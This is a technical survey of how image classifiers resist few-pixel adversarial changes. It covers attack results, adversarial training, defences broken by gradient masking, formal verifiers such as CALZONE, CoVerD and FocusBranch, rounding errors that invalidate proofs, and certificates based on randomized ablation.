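Tramèr and colleagues doubted the figure before testing it. They cite earlier work in which changing 25 pixels was enough to make people read an MNIST digit differently. By changing 55 pixels, an attacker can probably turn some digits into others, and a classifier that kept giving the original answer would then be wrong.

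### How much robustness current networks keep

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* has the most recent measurements. In the table below, the GRS column shows how many images were still classified correctly after the paper's gradient-guided random search. The last column counts an image as robust only if it also survived the three attacks in sparse-AutoAttack. The accuracies on unaltered pictures come from Zhong and Liu, who tested many of the same networks.

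| Networks | Trained against | N | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy, GRS | Robust accuracy, all four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | nothing | 5 | not given | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | nothing | 10 | not given | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, five networks | max-norm changes | 20 | 84.6–92.4% (four of them) | 3.1–8.5% | 2.6–7.4% |
| CIFAR-10, four networks | Euclidean changes | 20 | 89.8–95.2% | 6.4–11.8% | 3.9–11.1% |
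| CIFAR-10, sAT | few-pixel changes | 20 | 84.5% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | few-pixel changes | 20 | 89.8% | 58.0% | 56.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | nothing | 50 | not given | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet, three convolutional networks | max-norm changes | 50 | not given | 4.0–7.7% | 3.2–6.1% |
| ImageNet, XCiT | max-norm changes | 50 | not given | 26.4% | 23.4% |

Only sAT and sTRADES were presented as robust to few-pixel changes. The other defended networks come from the public collection RobustBench and were designed to withstand changes within different limits. Turning a single black pixel white exceeds the usual CIFAR-10 limits. It moves the picture a Euclidean distance of √3 (about 1.7), where the limit is 0.5, and changes each of the pixel's channels by 1, where the max-norm limit is 0.031. These other networks' failures at N = 20 are therefore evidence only against the broader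 claim that they withstand small changes of every kind.

Training against small changes still gave the CIFAR-10 networks some protection from large changes to a few pixels. The next table shows the robust accuracy of four networks as the budget grows. It uses the earlier version of GRS, which *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran at more budgets.

| CIFAR-10 network | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 15 | N = 20 | N = 30 |
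|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.8% | 0.1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Trained against max-norm changes (Gowal) | 45.2% | 22.5% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Trained against Euclidean changes (Sehwag) | 59.6% | 32.1% | 14.3% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Trained against few-pixel changes (sAT) | 71.2% | 57.3% | 45.9% | 34.2% | 19.7% |

With five pixels changed, the two networks trained against other kinds of change kept 45% and 60% accuracy, while the ordinary one kept about 6%. At 30 pixels, or 3% of the picture, the protection was almost gone. On MNIST, by contrast, Schott and colleagues found that Madry's defended network did worse than an ordinary one when a few pixels changed. Whether max-norm training helps against N-pixel attacks therefore seems to depend on the pictures and the network.

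Networks trained against changes with a small summed size do better. In Zhong and Liu's tests with sparse-AutoAttack at N = 20, two such networks kept accuracies of 16.9% and 16.8%, compared with 14.1% for the best of the eight networks trained against max-norm or Euclidean changes. This makes sense, since an attacker with a limit on the summed size often makes a few large changes. But these two networks were less accurate on unaltered pictures, at 80.7% and 76.2%.

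On ImageNet, the vision transformer XCiT stands out. GRS left 44.6% of its images unbroken at N = 20 and 14.5% at N = 100, compared with 17.2% and 0.9% for the ordinary network. XCiT's design may not be the reason, since its CIFAR-10 version kept 8.5%, only slightly more than the convolutional networks trained against the same kind of change. Part of its lead on ImageNet may also come from higher accuracy on unaltered images, but the paper does not report that accuracy.

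### Networks trained against sparse PGD

The two most robust networks, sAT and sTRADES, were trained on few-pixel attacks. For every batch of training pictures, Zhong and Liu ran 20 steps of sparse PGD, the gradient attack that selects pixels by score, and adjusted the weights to make the network classify the altered pictures correctly. sTRADES uses a loss that balances accuracy on unaltered pictures against stability under attack. The attack could change 120 pixels in training, six times as many as in the main tests, because a higher limit in training made the networks more robust.

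How robust these networks appear depends heavily on the attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that the two versions of sparse PGD left 75.0% and 75.4% of images unbroken on sAT, and 80.5% and 84.0% on sTRADES. Sparse-RS, which uses random swaps, left 35.2% on sAT and 61.4% on sTRADES. On sAT, the ensemble of attacks did no better than Sparse-RS alone, so sparse PGD found practically nothing that random swaps had missed.

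Zhong and Liu tested both networks with the ensemble and reported robust accuracies of 36.2% and 61.7%, close to the later results. They never claimed the higher figures. But testing sAT only with the attack it was trained on would have overestimated its robust accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

Other training runs show the same pattern, some much more strongly. The table compares networks trained on different few-pixel attacks, including the older gradient attack PGD₀, and tested on CIFAR-10 at N = 20. For sAT and sTRADES, the middle column gives the stronger of the two sparse PGD versions.

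| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under the training attack | Accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | 77.5% | 56.0% | 2.4% |
| PGD₀, with the loss used in sTRADES | 90.0% | 61.1% | 4.5% |
| One step of sparse PGD, N = 20 | 77.5% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| 20 steps of sparse PGD (sAT) | 84.5% | 75.3% | 36.2% |
| 20 steps of sparse PGD (sTRADES) | 89.8% | 81.7% | 61.7% |

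The one-step result comes from *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025), which aimed to reduce the computation this kind of training needs. The attack raised the network's accuracy from 77.5% on unaltered pictures to 90.4%, but the ensemble made it misclassify every image.

Training produces this gap because it optimises the network only to classify the attack's own images correctly. The network can achieve this by becoming insensitive to any 20 changed pixels, or by steering the attack towards harmless pixels. Steering is much easier when the attack takes only one step, because a single gradient determines which pixels change. Researchers call the result catastrophic overfitting.

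Zhong and colleagues tested whether the one-step attack had picked the wrong pixels or changed them by the wrong amount. They scaled the changes in its altered pictures to strengths ranging from full to a tenth. If the amounts had been the problem, some of the weaker versions should have fooled the network, but its accuracy never fell below 69.1%. The pixels that the one-step attack chose also differed greatly from those in the ensemble's successful pictures. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the choice of pixels was the main problem, which would explain why remedies developed for max-norm training, which adjust the size of the changes, didn't help much.

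With 20 steps, sparse PGD can try many sets of pixels, so it is harder to mislead. Some of the effect evidently remains in the sAT and sTRADES networks, because their gradients tend to rank the harmful pixels below the harmless ones. Training against Sparse-RS would avoid misleading gradients, but Zhong and Liu found that training with 20 steps of it gave trivial results. Zhong and colleagues instead smooth the loss, using softer labels and a balance between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack like the one in sTRADES. They report that this prevents the overfitting and narrows the gap between one-step and multi-step training.

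Random swaps, which don't depend on the gradient, also break far fewer images on sAT and sTRADES than on the other defended networks, so the robustness of these two networks is real. However, another experiment by Zhong and Liu shows that the figure of 58.0% for sTRADES is too high.

They attacked the same network with two solid patches of 3 × 3 pixels, each pixel in any colour, and its robust accuracy fell to 46.7%. Two such patches change at most 18 pixels, so every image this attack produces is inside the L0 ball for N = 20. The robust accuracy of sTRADES at 20 pixels is therefore no more than about 47%, although GRS had left 58.0% and the ensemble 61.7%. Both of those attacks could have placed their pixels in two small squares, but they evidently missed many of the harmful patches.

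The difference was even larger on ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes. A network trained with sAT still classified 61.2% of 500 pictures correctly when the ensemble could change any 200 pixels, but only 10.0% when the changes were confined to two 10 × 10 patches, which also cover at most 200 pixels.

Zhong and Liu take these results to suggest that networks cope badly with kinds of change they weren't trained on. That is probably right, since training with sparse PGD had mostly used scattered pixels. A solid patch may also do harm that its pixels would not do one at a time, and that a search that swaps single pixels would have trouble finding, but Zhong and Liu didn't test this explanation. Networks trained on patches of the right shape did much better against them, scoring 72.3% against two 3 × 3 patches on CIFAR-10.

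### Broad claims and impossible numbers

Critics have refuted several claims of robustness without trying an N-pixel attack, and sometimes a defence's own figures were enough to raise suspicion. For example, if an attacker may change every channel by up to 0.5, any picture can become the same mid-grey rectangle, because black can rise to 0.5 and white can fall to it. A classifier gives that rectangle one answer, which is right for only one class, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy at this limit cannot exceed 10%.

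Verma and Swami reported nearly 40% accuracy for their defence, one of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues examined. They had trained a group of networks whose yes-or-no outputs together formed a code word for each class. They took the steady fall in accuracy under stronger attacks as evidence that the defence did not rely on gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that it did, because accuracy should have fallen much further.

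They found that the code took logarithms at two points in a way that made the gradients numerically unstable. Verma and Swami had reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Removing the unnecessary steps and changing the loss cut this to below 20% at a limit of 0.031. Targeting each wrong class in turn, with five random starts, cut it to below 5%.

Nicholas Carlini raised the same objection in 2024 to Sabre, a defence that Alec Diallo and Paul Patras presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Sabre filters the frequencies in a picture and reconstructs it before classification, much like the sparse Fourier defence. Diallo and Patras claimed that it closed the gap between accuracy on ordinary and attacked inputs, and that it worked consistently across known and unknown attacks. Carlini replied that some of the reported accuracies were mathematically impossible, because an attacker allowed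 to change pictures that much could turn every one grey.

Carlini traced the results to a bug in the evaluation code that masked the gradients. Correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. Diallo and Patras then added a component that their paper had not described, but it contained another bug, and correcting one line of code reduced the accuracy below the baseline's. They changed the defence again, and Carlini reduced its accuracy to 0% by disabling one line during the attack.

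"Ensemble everything everywhere", by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, made a claim that was at least possible. Its defence gives the network noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. Attacks on the defence produced changes that looked to people like the target class, which seemed good evidence that the network had learned to see more as people do. Zhang and colleagues found that the noise and the way of combining predictions masked the gradients. Standard techniques for attacking defences that mask gradients produced the drop from 62% to 11%.

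Neither Carlini nor Zhang and colleagues tried an N-pixel attack, and one might not have worked. Masked gradients would not have stopped a random search over pixels, but fresh noise on every run might have, because it can make a useless change look like an improvement. "Ensemble everything everywhere" was tested against max-norm changes, so completely recolouring a few pixels would have exceeded the limit at which it reported 62%. Sabre's makers had claimed consistency even against unknown attacks, so a successful few-pixel attack would have been evidence against that claim.

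## Can robustness to N pixels be proved without trying every case?

For small networks, robustness to changes in a few pixels can be proved without trying every case. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no image in the L0 ball changes a network's answer. It saves time by ruling out failures for a whole set of images in a single calculation. Trying every five-pixel change to one MNIST digit would take billions of years, but the newest verifier proved most of its test digits safe within minutes. The proof covers every pixel value from 0 to 1, including values between the 256 stored levels.

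### A lower bound for the whole ball

For a linear classifier, adding up the N largest pixel contributions gives the lowest margin in the ball. For a ReLU network, which isn't linear, a verifier can look for a linear function that stays below the margin everywhere in the ball. If that function's lowest value there is positive, every image in the ball has a positive margin.

To find such a function, the verifier replaces each ReLU with a straight line. Suppose the input z of a ReLU stays between $l$ and $u$, where $l$ is negative and $u$ is positive. The output then never rises above the line that joins its values at the two ends:

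$$\max(0, z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

The verifier uses this upper line when the ReLU's output lowers the margin, and a line that stays at or below the ReLU, such as 0 or z, when the output raises it.

Take a picture with three greyscale pixels a, b and c, all black (0), and a network with the margin

$$m = 1.2 - \max(0,\; a - b) - b - 0.1c.$$

The difference a − b can range from −1 to 1, so the upper line is (a − b + 1)/2. Putting it in place of the ReLU gives

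$$m \ge 0.7 - 0.5a - 0.5b - 0.1c.$$

The right-hand side is 0.7 for the original picture. Turning either a or b white lowers it by 0.5, and turning c white lowers it by 0.1. If only one pixel can change, the lowest possible value is 0.2, which proves the picture safe at N = 1. Changing both a and b lowers it to −0.3, so the proof fails at N = 2.

The network is in fact safe at N = 2 too, because the lowest margin that any two changes can produce is 0.1. The bound reaches −0.3 when a and b are both white, but the true margin there is 0.2. In that picture a − b is 0, so the ReLU outputs 0, while the line that replaced it gives 0.5.

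If the constant in the margin were 0.9 instead of 1.2, the bound at N = 2 would be −0.6. This time the failure would be real, because turning pixel a white would lower the margin to −0.1. The bound is negative for both networks, so it can't show which one is safe, and the verifier has to return "unknown" rather than "unsafe".

In a deeper network, the verifier works through the layers in order, using the N largest contributions to find the range of each ReLU's input and then drawing the lines. Each line adds some slack, which builds up across the layers. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, measured how often the bound is good enough on its own at N = 1, using the first 100 test images for each network. They compared it with the exact answers from CALZONE, a slower verifier. Fashion-MNIST, the second collection in the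 table, contains greyscale pictures of clothes in the same format as MNIST.

| Networks | Correctly classified | Safe from every one-pixel change | Proved safe by the bound alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, four convolutional | 94–99 | 93–95 | 0–57 |
| Fashion-MNIST, two convolutional | 83 and 86 | 75 and 83 | 0 and 0 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 70 | 61 | 0 |

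On the CIFAR-10 network, the bound gave "unknown" for all 61 images that no one-pixel change can break. The exact answers show that the network's robust accuracy against one-pixel attacks is 61% on the images tested, whatever colour the attacker picks. An exhaustive search could show this only for the stored colour levels.

### Larger sets that cover smaller ones

When the bound fails for the whole ball, the verifier can divide the problem. Suppose it lets 50 chosen pixels of a digit take any values at once and holds the other 734 fixed. If it proves that the classifier's answer never changes, then an attacker can't change the answer by recolouring only five of the 50. This one proof covers all 2,118,760 sets of five pixels that can be chosen from the 50.

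The verifier needs enough of these larger sets, or blocks, to cover every possible attack. A covering design is a collection of equally large blocks in which every set of N pixels lies inside at least one block. For a picture with seven pixels and N = 2, these seven blocks of three pixels are enough:

$$\{1,2,3\},\ \{1,4,5\},\ \{1,6,7\},\ \{2,4,6\},\ \{2,5,7\},\ \{3,4,7\},\ \{3,5,6\}.$$

Each block contains three pairs, and each of the 21 pairs appears in exactly one block. The verifier therefore needs seven proofs instead of 21.

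The saving is far greater for a real picture. An MNIST digit has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels. Dividing that number by the number of five-pixel sets in one block gives a lower bound on the number of blocks needed to cover them all.

| Pixels in a block | Five-pixel sets in a block | Blocks needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.4 trillion |
| 20 | 15,504 | 157 million |
| 50 | 2,118,760 | 1.15 million |
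| 100 | 75,287,520 | 32,369 |
| 200 | 2,535,650,040 | 962 |

Actual coverings usually need more blocks than this, because some sets end up in several blocks. But very large blocks aren't always best, because freeing 200 pixels at once permits changes far beyond a five-pixel attack and makes the proof more likely to fail. The network may misclassify some images with up to 200 changed pixels, although no five-pixel change can fool it.

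### Splitting the blocks that fail

CALZONE, which Yuval Shapira, Eran Avneri and Dana Drachsler-Cohen presented in 2023, combines covering designs with an ordinary verifier for boxes. A box is a set of images in which each pixel has its own range, independent of the others. As Deng and colleagues describe it, CALZONE works as follows:

1. Test sample blocks of different sizes, to estimate how often a proof succeeds at each size and how long it takes.
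2. Use these estimates to choose the block sizes with the lowest expected total time.
3. Cover the picture with blocks and try to prove each one safe.
4. Cover each block that fails with smaller blocks, and try those.
5. If a block of exactly N pixels fails, give it to an exact solver.

The three-pixel network shows why splitting helps. At N = 2 the proof failed with all three pixels free, so the verifier tries the three pairs. If only a and c can change, b stays black and a − b never goes below zero, so the ReLU passes on its input. The margin is then exactly 1.2 − a − 0.1c, which is at least 0.1. If only b and c can change, the ReLU always outputs 0 and the margin is 1.2 − b − 0.1c, which is also at least 0.1, so both pairs are safe. If only a and b can change, a − b still ranges from −1 to 1, so the bound remains −0.3 and this pair goes to the exact solver.

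The exact solver uses mixed-integer linear programming, which finds the minimum of a linear function when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU whose state is uncertain gets a variable that is 1 if the ReLU passes on its input and 0 if it outputs 0. Once these variables are fixed, the network is linear. In the example, the margin is 1.2 − (a − b) − b = 1.2 − a if a is at least as large as b, and 1.2 − b otherwise. Both are at least 0.2, so the last pair is safe too, which completes the proof for N = 2.

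With the constant at 0.9, the solver would find a negative minimum and return the picture with a white pixel. Given enough time, the method always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. In practice it may run out of time, since every uncertain ReLU can double the number of cases.

Deng and colleagues also tried giving the solver the whole problem at once, with the pixel limit as a constraint. For limits of three to six pixels, it didn't prove a single image safe on any convolutional network, so dividing the problem first evidently helps a lot.

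*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* introduces CoVerD, the successor to CALZONE. Its first covering can mix blocks of different sizes. To choose a covering, CoVerD predicts how many blocks of each size each candidate would contain and estimates how long that candidate would take to test. It may still have to test around a million blocks for one image.

### A tighter bound inside each block

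CALZONE and CoVerD try to prove a stronger condition than robustness to N pixels requires. If a block has 50 pixels, they try to prove that the answer stays the same under any change to all 50, even when an attacker can change only five. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen changed CoVerD to use the L0 ball inside each block, where at most N of the block's pixels may change. The bound then adds up only the N largest contributions in the block. Earlier researchers had used this sum for greyscale pixels between 0 and 1, and Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extended it to colour pixels and other ranges.

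They also worked out that this bound covers the convex hull of the two-pixel ball, which consists of all weighted averages of pictures in the ball. Suppose one picture in the ball has pixels a and b turned white, and another has c and d turned white. Their average has four mid-grey pixels, so it lies outside the ball, but a linear function that is positive for both pictures must also be positive for their average.

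Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove a rule for which pictures belong to the hull. They measure how far each pixel has moved as a fraction of the distance to the limit of its range, and for a colour pixel they take the largest fraction among its channels. A valid picture is in the hull if these fractions add up to N or less. At N = 2, the hull includes pictures in which 20 pixels have each moved a tenth of the way to white.

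A linear bound gives the same result for the ball as for its convex hull. If any image in the hull would fool the network, the result must be "unknown", even when no two-pixel attack succeeds. This is one reason the bound so often fails on the full image.

A simpler shape has almost the same volume as the hull in large pictures. It follows the same rule about fractions but doesn't require pixel values to be valid, so one pixel can make the whole change by moving N times as far as its valid range allows. Its bound is therefore N times the largest contribution. In Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's worked example, one unit starts at 3.95, and the three inputs can lower it by 11.55, 3 and 1.4. At N = 2, subtracting the two largest contributions gives a minimum of −10.6, subtracting all three gives −12, and subtracting twice the largest gives −19.15. Only the first method proved the desired property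 after the bounds had passed through the rest of the network.

In tests on random blocks of up to 200 pixels, the sum of the N largest contributions never did worse than the box. Doubling or tripling the largest contribution did much worse than the sum when N was above 1, and worse than even the box when N was above 4. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen then timed CoVerD on each network at the largest pixel budget in its tests. The new bound made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times faster, with an average of about three times. These runs used eight A100 graphics processors, with a limit of five hours per image.

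### Fixing pixels one at a time

All these methods require every changed pixel to lie inside one block. Deng and colleagues' verifier, FocusBranch, drops this requirement. It works with statements such as "pixel 300 is one of the changed pixels, and the other four can be anywhere". It bounds the margin by adding pixel 300's contribution to the four largest contributions from the remaining pixels. If pixel 300 does little harm, this total is smaller than the sum of the five largest contributions, so the proof is more likely to succeed.

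A single successful proof of this kind rules out attacks on every five-pixel set that contains pixel 300, about 15.5 billion sets for an MNIST digit. If the proof fails, FocusBranch adds a second pixel and tries each pair, then each triple if necessary. It skips any pair that contains a pixel it has already proved safe, so if 30 of the 784 pixels fail when tested singly, it tries only 435 pairs instead of 306,936.

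In the three-pixel network with N = 2, the statement "c is one of the changed pixels" gives a bound of 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.1, which settles both pairs that contain c. The statements about a and b both fail, so the pair a and b still has to go to the exact solver.

The second way of branching uses covering designs, with a looser condition than before. For N = 4, FocusBranch might try to prove robustness to attacks in which at least two of the changed pixels belong to the set {1, 3, 7, 8}, while the other two can be anywhere. If the proof fails, it replaces that set with {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}. Each of the six pairs in the original set appears in at least one of these, so the three narrower cases together cover the original one.

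Before it starts, FocusBranch samples both kinds of case and chooses the plan with the lowest estimated time. On fully connected networks, it usually begins by restricting only some of the changed pixels to a set. On convolutional networks, it nearly always restricts all of them to one block, as the earlier tools do. Deng and colleagues explain that in a convolutional network, a few pixels account for most of the bound. If even one changed pixel can be anywhere, it can fall on the worst of them.

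### How many images can a verifier settle?

Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 13 networks: ten for MNIST, two for Fashion-MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. They used 100 images per network, except for the largest MNIST network and the CIFAR-10 network, where they used ten each. They ran the tests on a computer with a 48-core processor and four H100 graphics processors, with a limit of 30 minutes per image, or an hour on the largest network.

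They first removed images the network misclassified and images with a known counterexample within the budget. For the greyscale networks, they had searched for counterexamples with σ-zero, the gradient attack that tries to change as few entries as possible. The table shows how many of the remaining images FocusBranch proved safe. The two networks with ten images each appear only at N = 3.

| N | Images left to verify | Proved safe | Share |
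|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% |

At N = 5, CoVerD proved 100 of the same 740 images safe within the time limit, and CoVerD with the tighter bound proved 375. Of the images FocusBranch proved safe, only 7.4% needed the exact solver, so nearly all the work was computing bounds.

Part of FocusBranch's lead comes from testing many cases at once on a graphics processor. When Deng and colleagues ran both tools on one processor with no parallel work, mostly at N = 5 and 6, FocusBranch proved 432 images safe and CoVerD with the tighter bound proved 352. FocusBranch's advantage came from the fully connected networks. On the convolutional networks, it proved 140 images safe and CoVerD proved 155.

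The 86.6% overstates robust accuracy because it excludes the images that were easiest to break. The 11 networks tested at N = 5 correctly classified 1,058 of their combined 1,100 images. Of these 1,058, 318 had a known counterexample, 641 were proved safe, and 99 were still undecided when time ran out. The networks' combined robust accuracy against five-pixel attacks is therefore between 58.3%, if none of the undecided images are safe, and 67.3%, if all of them are.

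For one convolutional MNIST network, the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy at N = 5 are equal. The network classified 94 of its 100 images correctly. Of those 94, 27 had known counterexamples, and FocusBranch proved the other 67 safe. Its robust accuracy on the 100 images is therefore exactly 67%, and no future attack can lower it.

Colour images are much harder, because changing three pixels changes nine numbers. Of the ten CIFAR-10 images, the network misclassified one, and four others had known counterexamples at N = 3. FocusBranch proved four of the remaining five safe, relying heavily on the exact solver. Ten images are too few to say much about this network, which classified only 70 of 100 images correctly in the one-pixel test.

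The networks are also small by current standards. Most have between a few hundred and about 5,000 units, and the largest has 34,688. Deng and colleagues trained five of them to resist few-pixel changes, which generally makes a proof easier. Researchers attacked the defended CIFAR-10 networks, such as sAT and sTRADES, at N = 20, where each picture has about 5 × 10⁴¹ possible sets of 20 pixels. Classifiers designed from the start to have a guarantee can use larger networks, but that doesn't prove anything about an existing classifier.

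A "verified" result covers one image, one network and one pixel budget. Deng and colleagues show several images that are safe at some N but have a counterexample at N + 1. Every new image needs its own proof, and so does a retrained network, because its weights have changed.

### Proofs that rounding errors defeated

The proofs described so far also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of nearly every step. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives a simple example. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ should be 1, and double precision gives that answer, but single precision, a common number format for running networks, gives 0. The order of the steps also matters, since subtracting before adding the 1 gives the right answer in both formats. Two computers can therefore get different scores from the same network and picture.

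Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such errors can make a verifier's proof false. They attacked MIPVerify, a verifier that gives the whole problem to an exact solver, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist max-norm changes. They proceeded in three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify is about to change its answer, so that it reports the image as robust but would not do so if the image were darker by another ten-millionth.
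2. Use the verifier to find the permitted picture with the lowest margin, which is now barely above zero.
3. Add random changes of up to 0.0000002 to small patches of that picture, and keep those that lower the margin the network actually computes.

The third step works because rounding makes the computed scores jump slightly, even when no ReLU switches on or off, and one of these jumps can push the margin below zero. Jia and Rinard found images that the real network misclassified, although the verifier had reported that none existed. They had to search separately for each way of computing the convolutional layers because each rounds differently.

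These attacks changed many pixels slightly, so they don't refute any proof about N-pixel attacks. But the weakness isn't specific to max-norm changes. MIPVerify uses a commercial solver, Gurobi, which FocusBranch also uses for its hardest cases. Deng and colleagues' theorem that FocusBranch gives correct proofs explicitly assumes the solver is correct.

How much rounding errors matter depends on the size of the proved margin and on who supplied the network. Jia and Rinard chose images that were almost exactly on the boundary between two answers. If a verifier proves that the margin of an ordinary digit stays above 0.1, rounding errors of around a millionth won't change the result. But FocusBranch accepts any bound above zero, so the word "verified" alone doesn't show how large the proved margin was. The danger is greater when an attacker supplies the network. Jia and Rinard also built networks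 with weights chosen to cause large rounding errors, which made CROWN, a verifier based on linear bounds, give wrong results.

They argue that adjusting a verifier's settings can't solve the problem and that the proof has to account for rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) does this for a different type of verifier, which uses a limit on how fast the scores can change. It calculates how far rounding could move the scores for any permitted input and requires the margin to be larger than that. This made little difference to the share of images it could prove safe, except on CIFAR-10.

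Programming errors can also make a proof wrong. Deng and colleagues discovered one in auto_LiRPA, a software library for computing linear bounds, because it reported some images as verified when attacks and other verifiers had already found counterexamples for them. The library's method for few-pixel changes is sound, but its code was written for inputs between 0 and 1. Some networks rescale their inputs first, so that white might be stored as 2.8, and the code then left out most of the changes an attacker could make to a black pixel.

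## How much robustness can a classifier be built to guarantee?

A verifier has to analyze a network as it is, which has limited verification against N-pixel attacks to small networks. A designer can instead build a classifier in which a few pixels have little influence on the answer. The guarantee then comes from how the classifier combines its evidence, so it holds however large and complicated the networks inside it are.

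### Voting on mostly hidden pictures

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, get this effect with a method called randomised ablation. It makes many copies of an image and hides most of each copy, leaving only k randomly chosen pixels visible. A network called the base classifier assigns a class to each copy, and the most common class becomes the prediction. The network must distinguish hidden pixels from black ones, so Levine and Feizi store a grey level s as the pair (s, 1 − s). Black becomes (0, 1), white becomes (1, 0), and a hidden pixel is (0, 0).

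Suppose an attacker changes N of the V pixels. A copy that shows none of the changed pixels is the same as it was before the attack, so it gets the same vote. There are $\binom{V}{k}$ ways to choose the visible pixels, and $\binom{V-N}{k}$ of them avoid all N changed ones. The chance that a copy shows at least one changed pixel is therefore

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{V-N}{k}}{\binom{V}{k}}.$$

At worst, all of these copies voted for the winner before the attack and now vote for a single rival. The winner's share falls by at most Δ, so a class that starts with more than ½ + Δ of the votes still has a majority. This guarantee, called the certificate, holds for any choice of N pixels, any new colours and any base classifier.

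For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, of which each copy shows 45, the formula gives these values:

| Changed pixels (N) | Copies that show a changed pixel | Votes the winner needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 21.1% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 37.8% | 87.8% |
| 11 | 48.0% | 98.0% |
| 12 | 51.1% | no share is enough |

When an attacker changes twelve pixels, more than half of the copies show at least one of them, so even a unanimous vote can't guarantee the prediction. Showing fewer pixels in each copy raises this limit but makes the copies harder to recognise. With five pixels shown (k = 5), a unanimous vote would certify a prediction against changes to 101 pixels, but the classifier gets only 32% of digits right. With k = 100, it gets 98.8% right but can certify predictions against a median of only four changed pixels.

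A digit has about 4 × 10⁷³ possible copies with 45 visible pixels, too many to classify. Levine and Feizi draw 1,000 copies to find the leading class and another 10,000 to estimate its share. From that estimate they calculate a lower limit, which has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the true share. If the classifier labels 8,900 of the 10,000 copies "seven", the lower limit is about 88.5%, above the 87.8% required to certify eight pixels. If it labels 8,800 "seven", the observed share is 88.0%, but the lower limit is just under 87.5%, so the certificate covers only seven pixels.

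Each certificate therefore has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. Levine and Feizi repeated their MNIST and ImageNet tests with 100,000 copies and a 0.1% chance of error, and the median certificates stayed the same. A smaller limitation is that the certificate applies to the vote over all possible copies, while the running classifier draws a fresh sample each time and abstains if the result is too close.

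### The price in accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested several values of k on each collection. The median in the table is the largest N at which the classifier is certified to be right on at least half of the test images, with misclassified images counted as failures. The last column follows from the formula for Δ.

| Collection | Visible pixels (k) | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Accuracy with ablation | Median certificate | Highest possible certificate |
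|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 93.0% | 85.2% | 4 | 4 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 | 34 |

On MNIST, the guarantee lowers accuracy by about two percentage points. On CIFAR-10, it lowers accuracy by almost 15 points at k = 75, probably because a small photograph is hard to recognise from 7% of its pixels. Part of this loss may be avoidable. The base classifier for k = 75 correctly classified 99% of the ablated training pictures but only 74% of the ablated test pictures, so it had memorised much of its training set.

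The ImageNet median of 16 pixels is low mainly because the classifier misclassifies 39% of the 400 test images. Among the images it classifies correctly, the median certificate is 33 pixels, one fewer than the maximum any vote could certify.

### Larger certificates

*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) improved the guarantee by also using the runner-up's votes. The attacked copies can lower the winner's share of the votes by at most Δ and raise a rival's by at most Δ, so a lead of more than 2Δ is enough. At eight pixels on MNIST, 2Δ is 75.6%. A digit with 85% of the votes falls short of the 87.8% needed to guarantee a majority after the attack, but if its closest rival has 5%, its lead of 80 percentage points is still enough to certify the prediction.

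With 100,000 copies per image and a 0.1% chance of error, this raised the share of images certified at five pixels from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet. Jia and colleagues also certify that the correct class stays among the three with the most votes, which is easier. At five pixels, this holds for 78.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 69.2% of ImageNet images.

They also proved that the vote shares alone cannot certify a larger budget. For any budget above the certified one, there is a base classifier with the same vote shares for which an attack within that budget makes the winning class lose or tie. Certifying a larger budget therefore requires more information about the base classifier or a different design.

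In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) instead divide the pixels into separate sets and train a small network on each set. Their MNIST classifier has 60 networks, each receiving about 13 pixels spread evenly over the image. A changed pixel can affect only the network that uses it, so it can change at most one vote.

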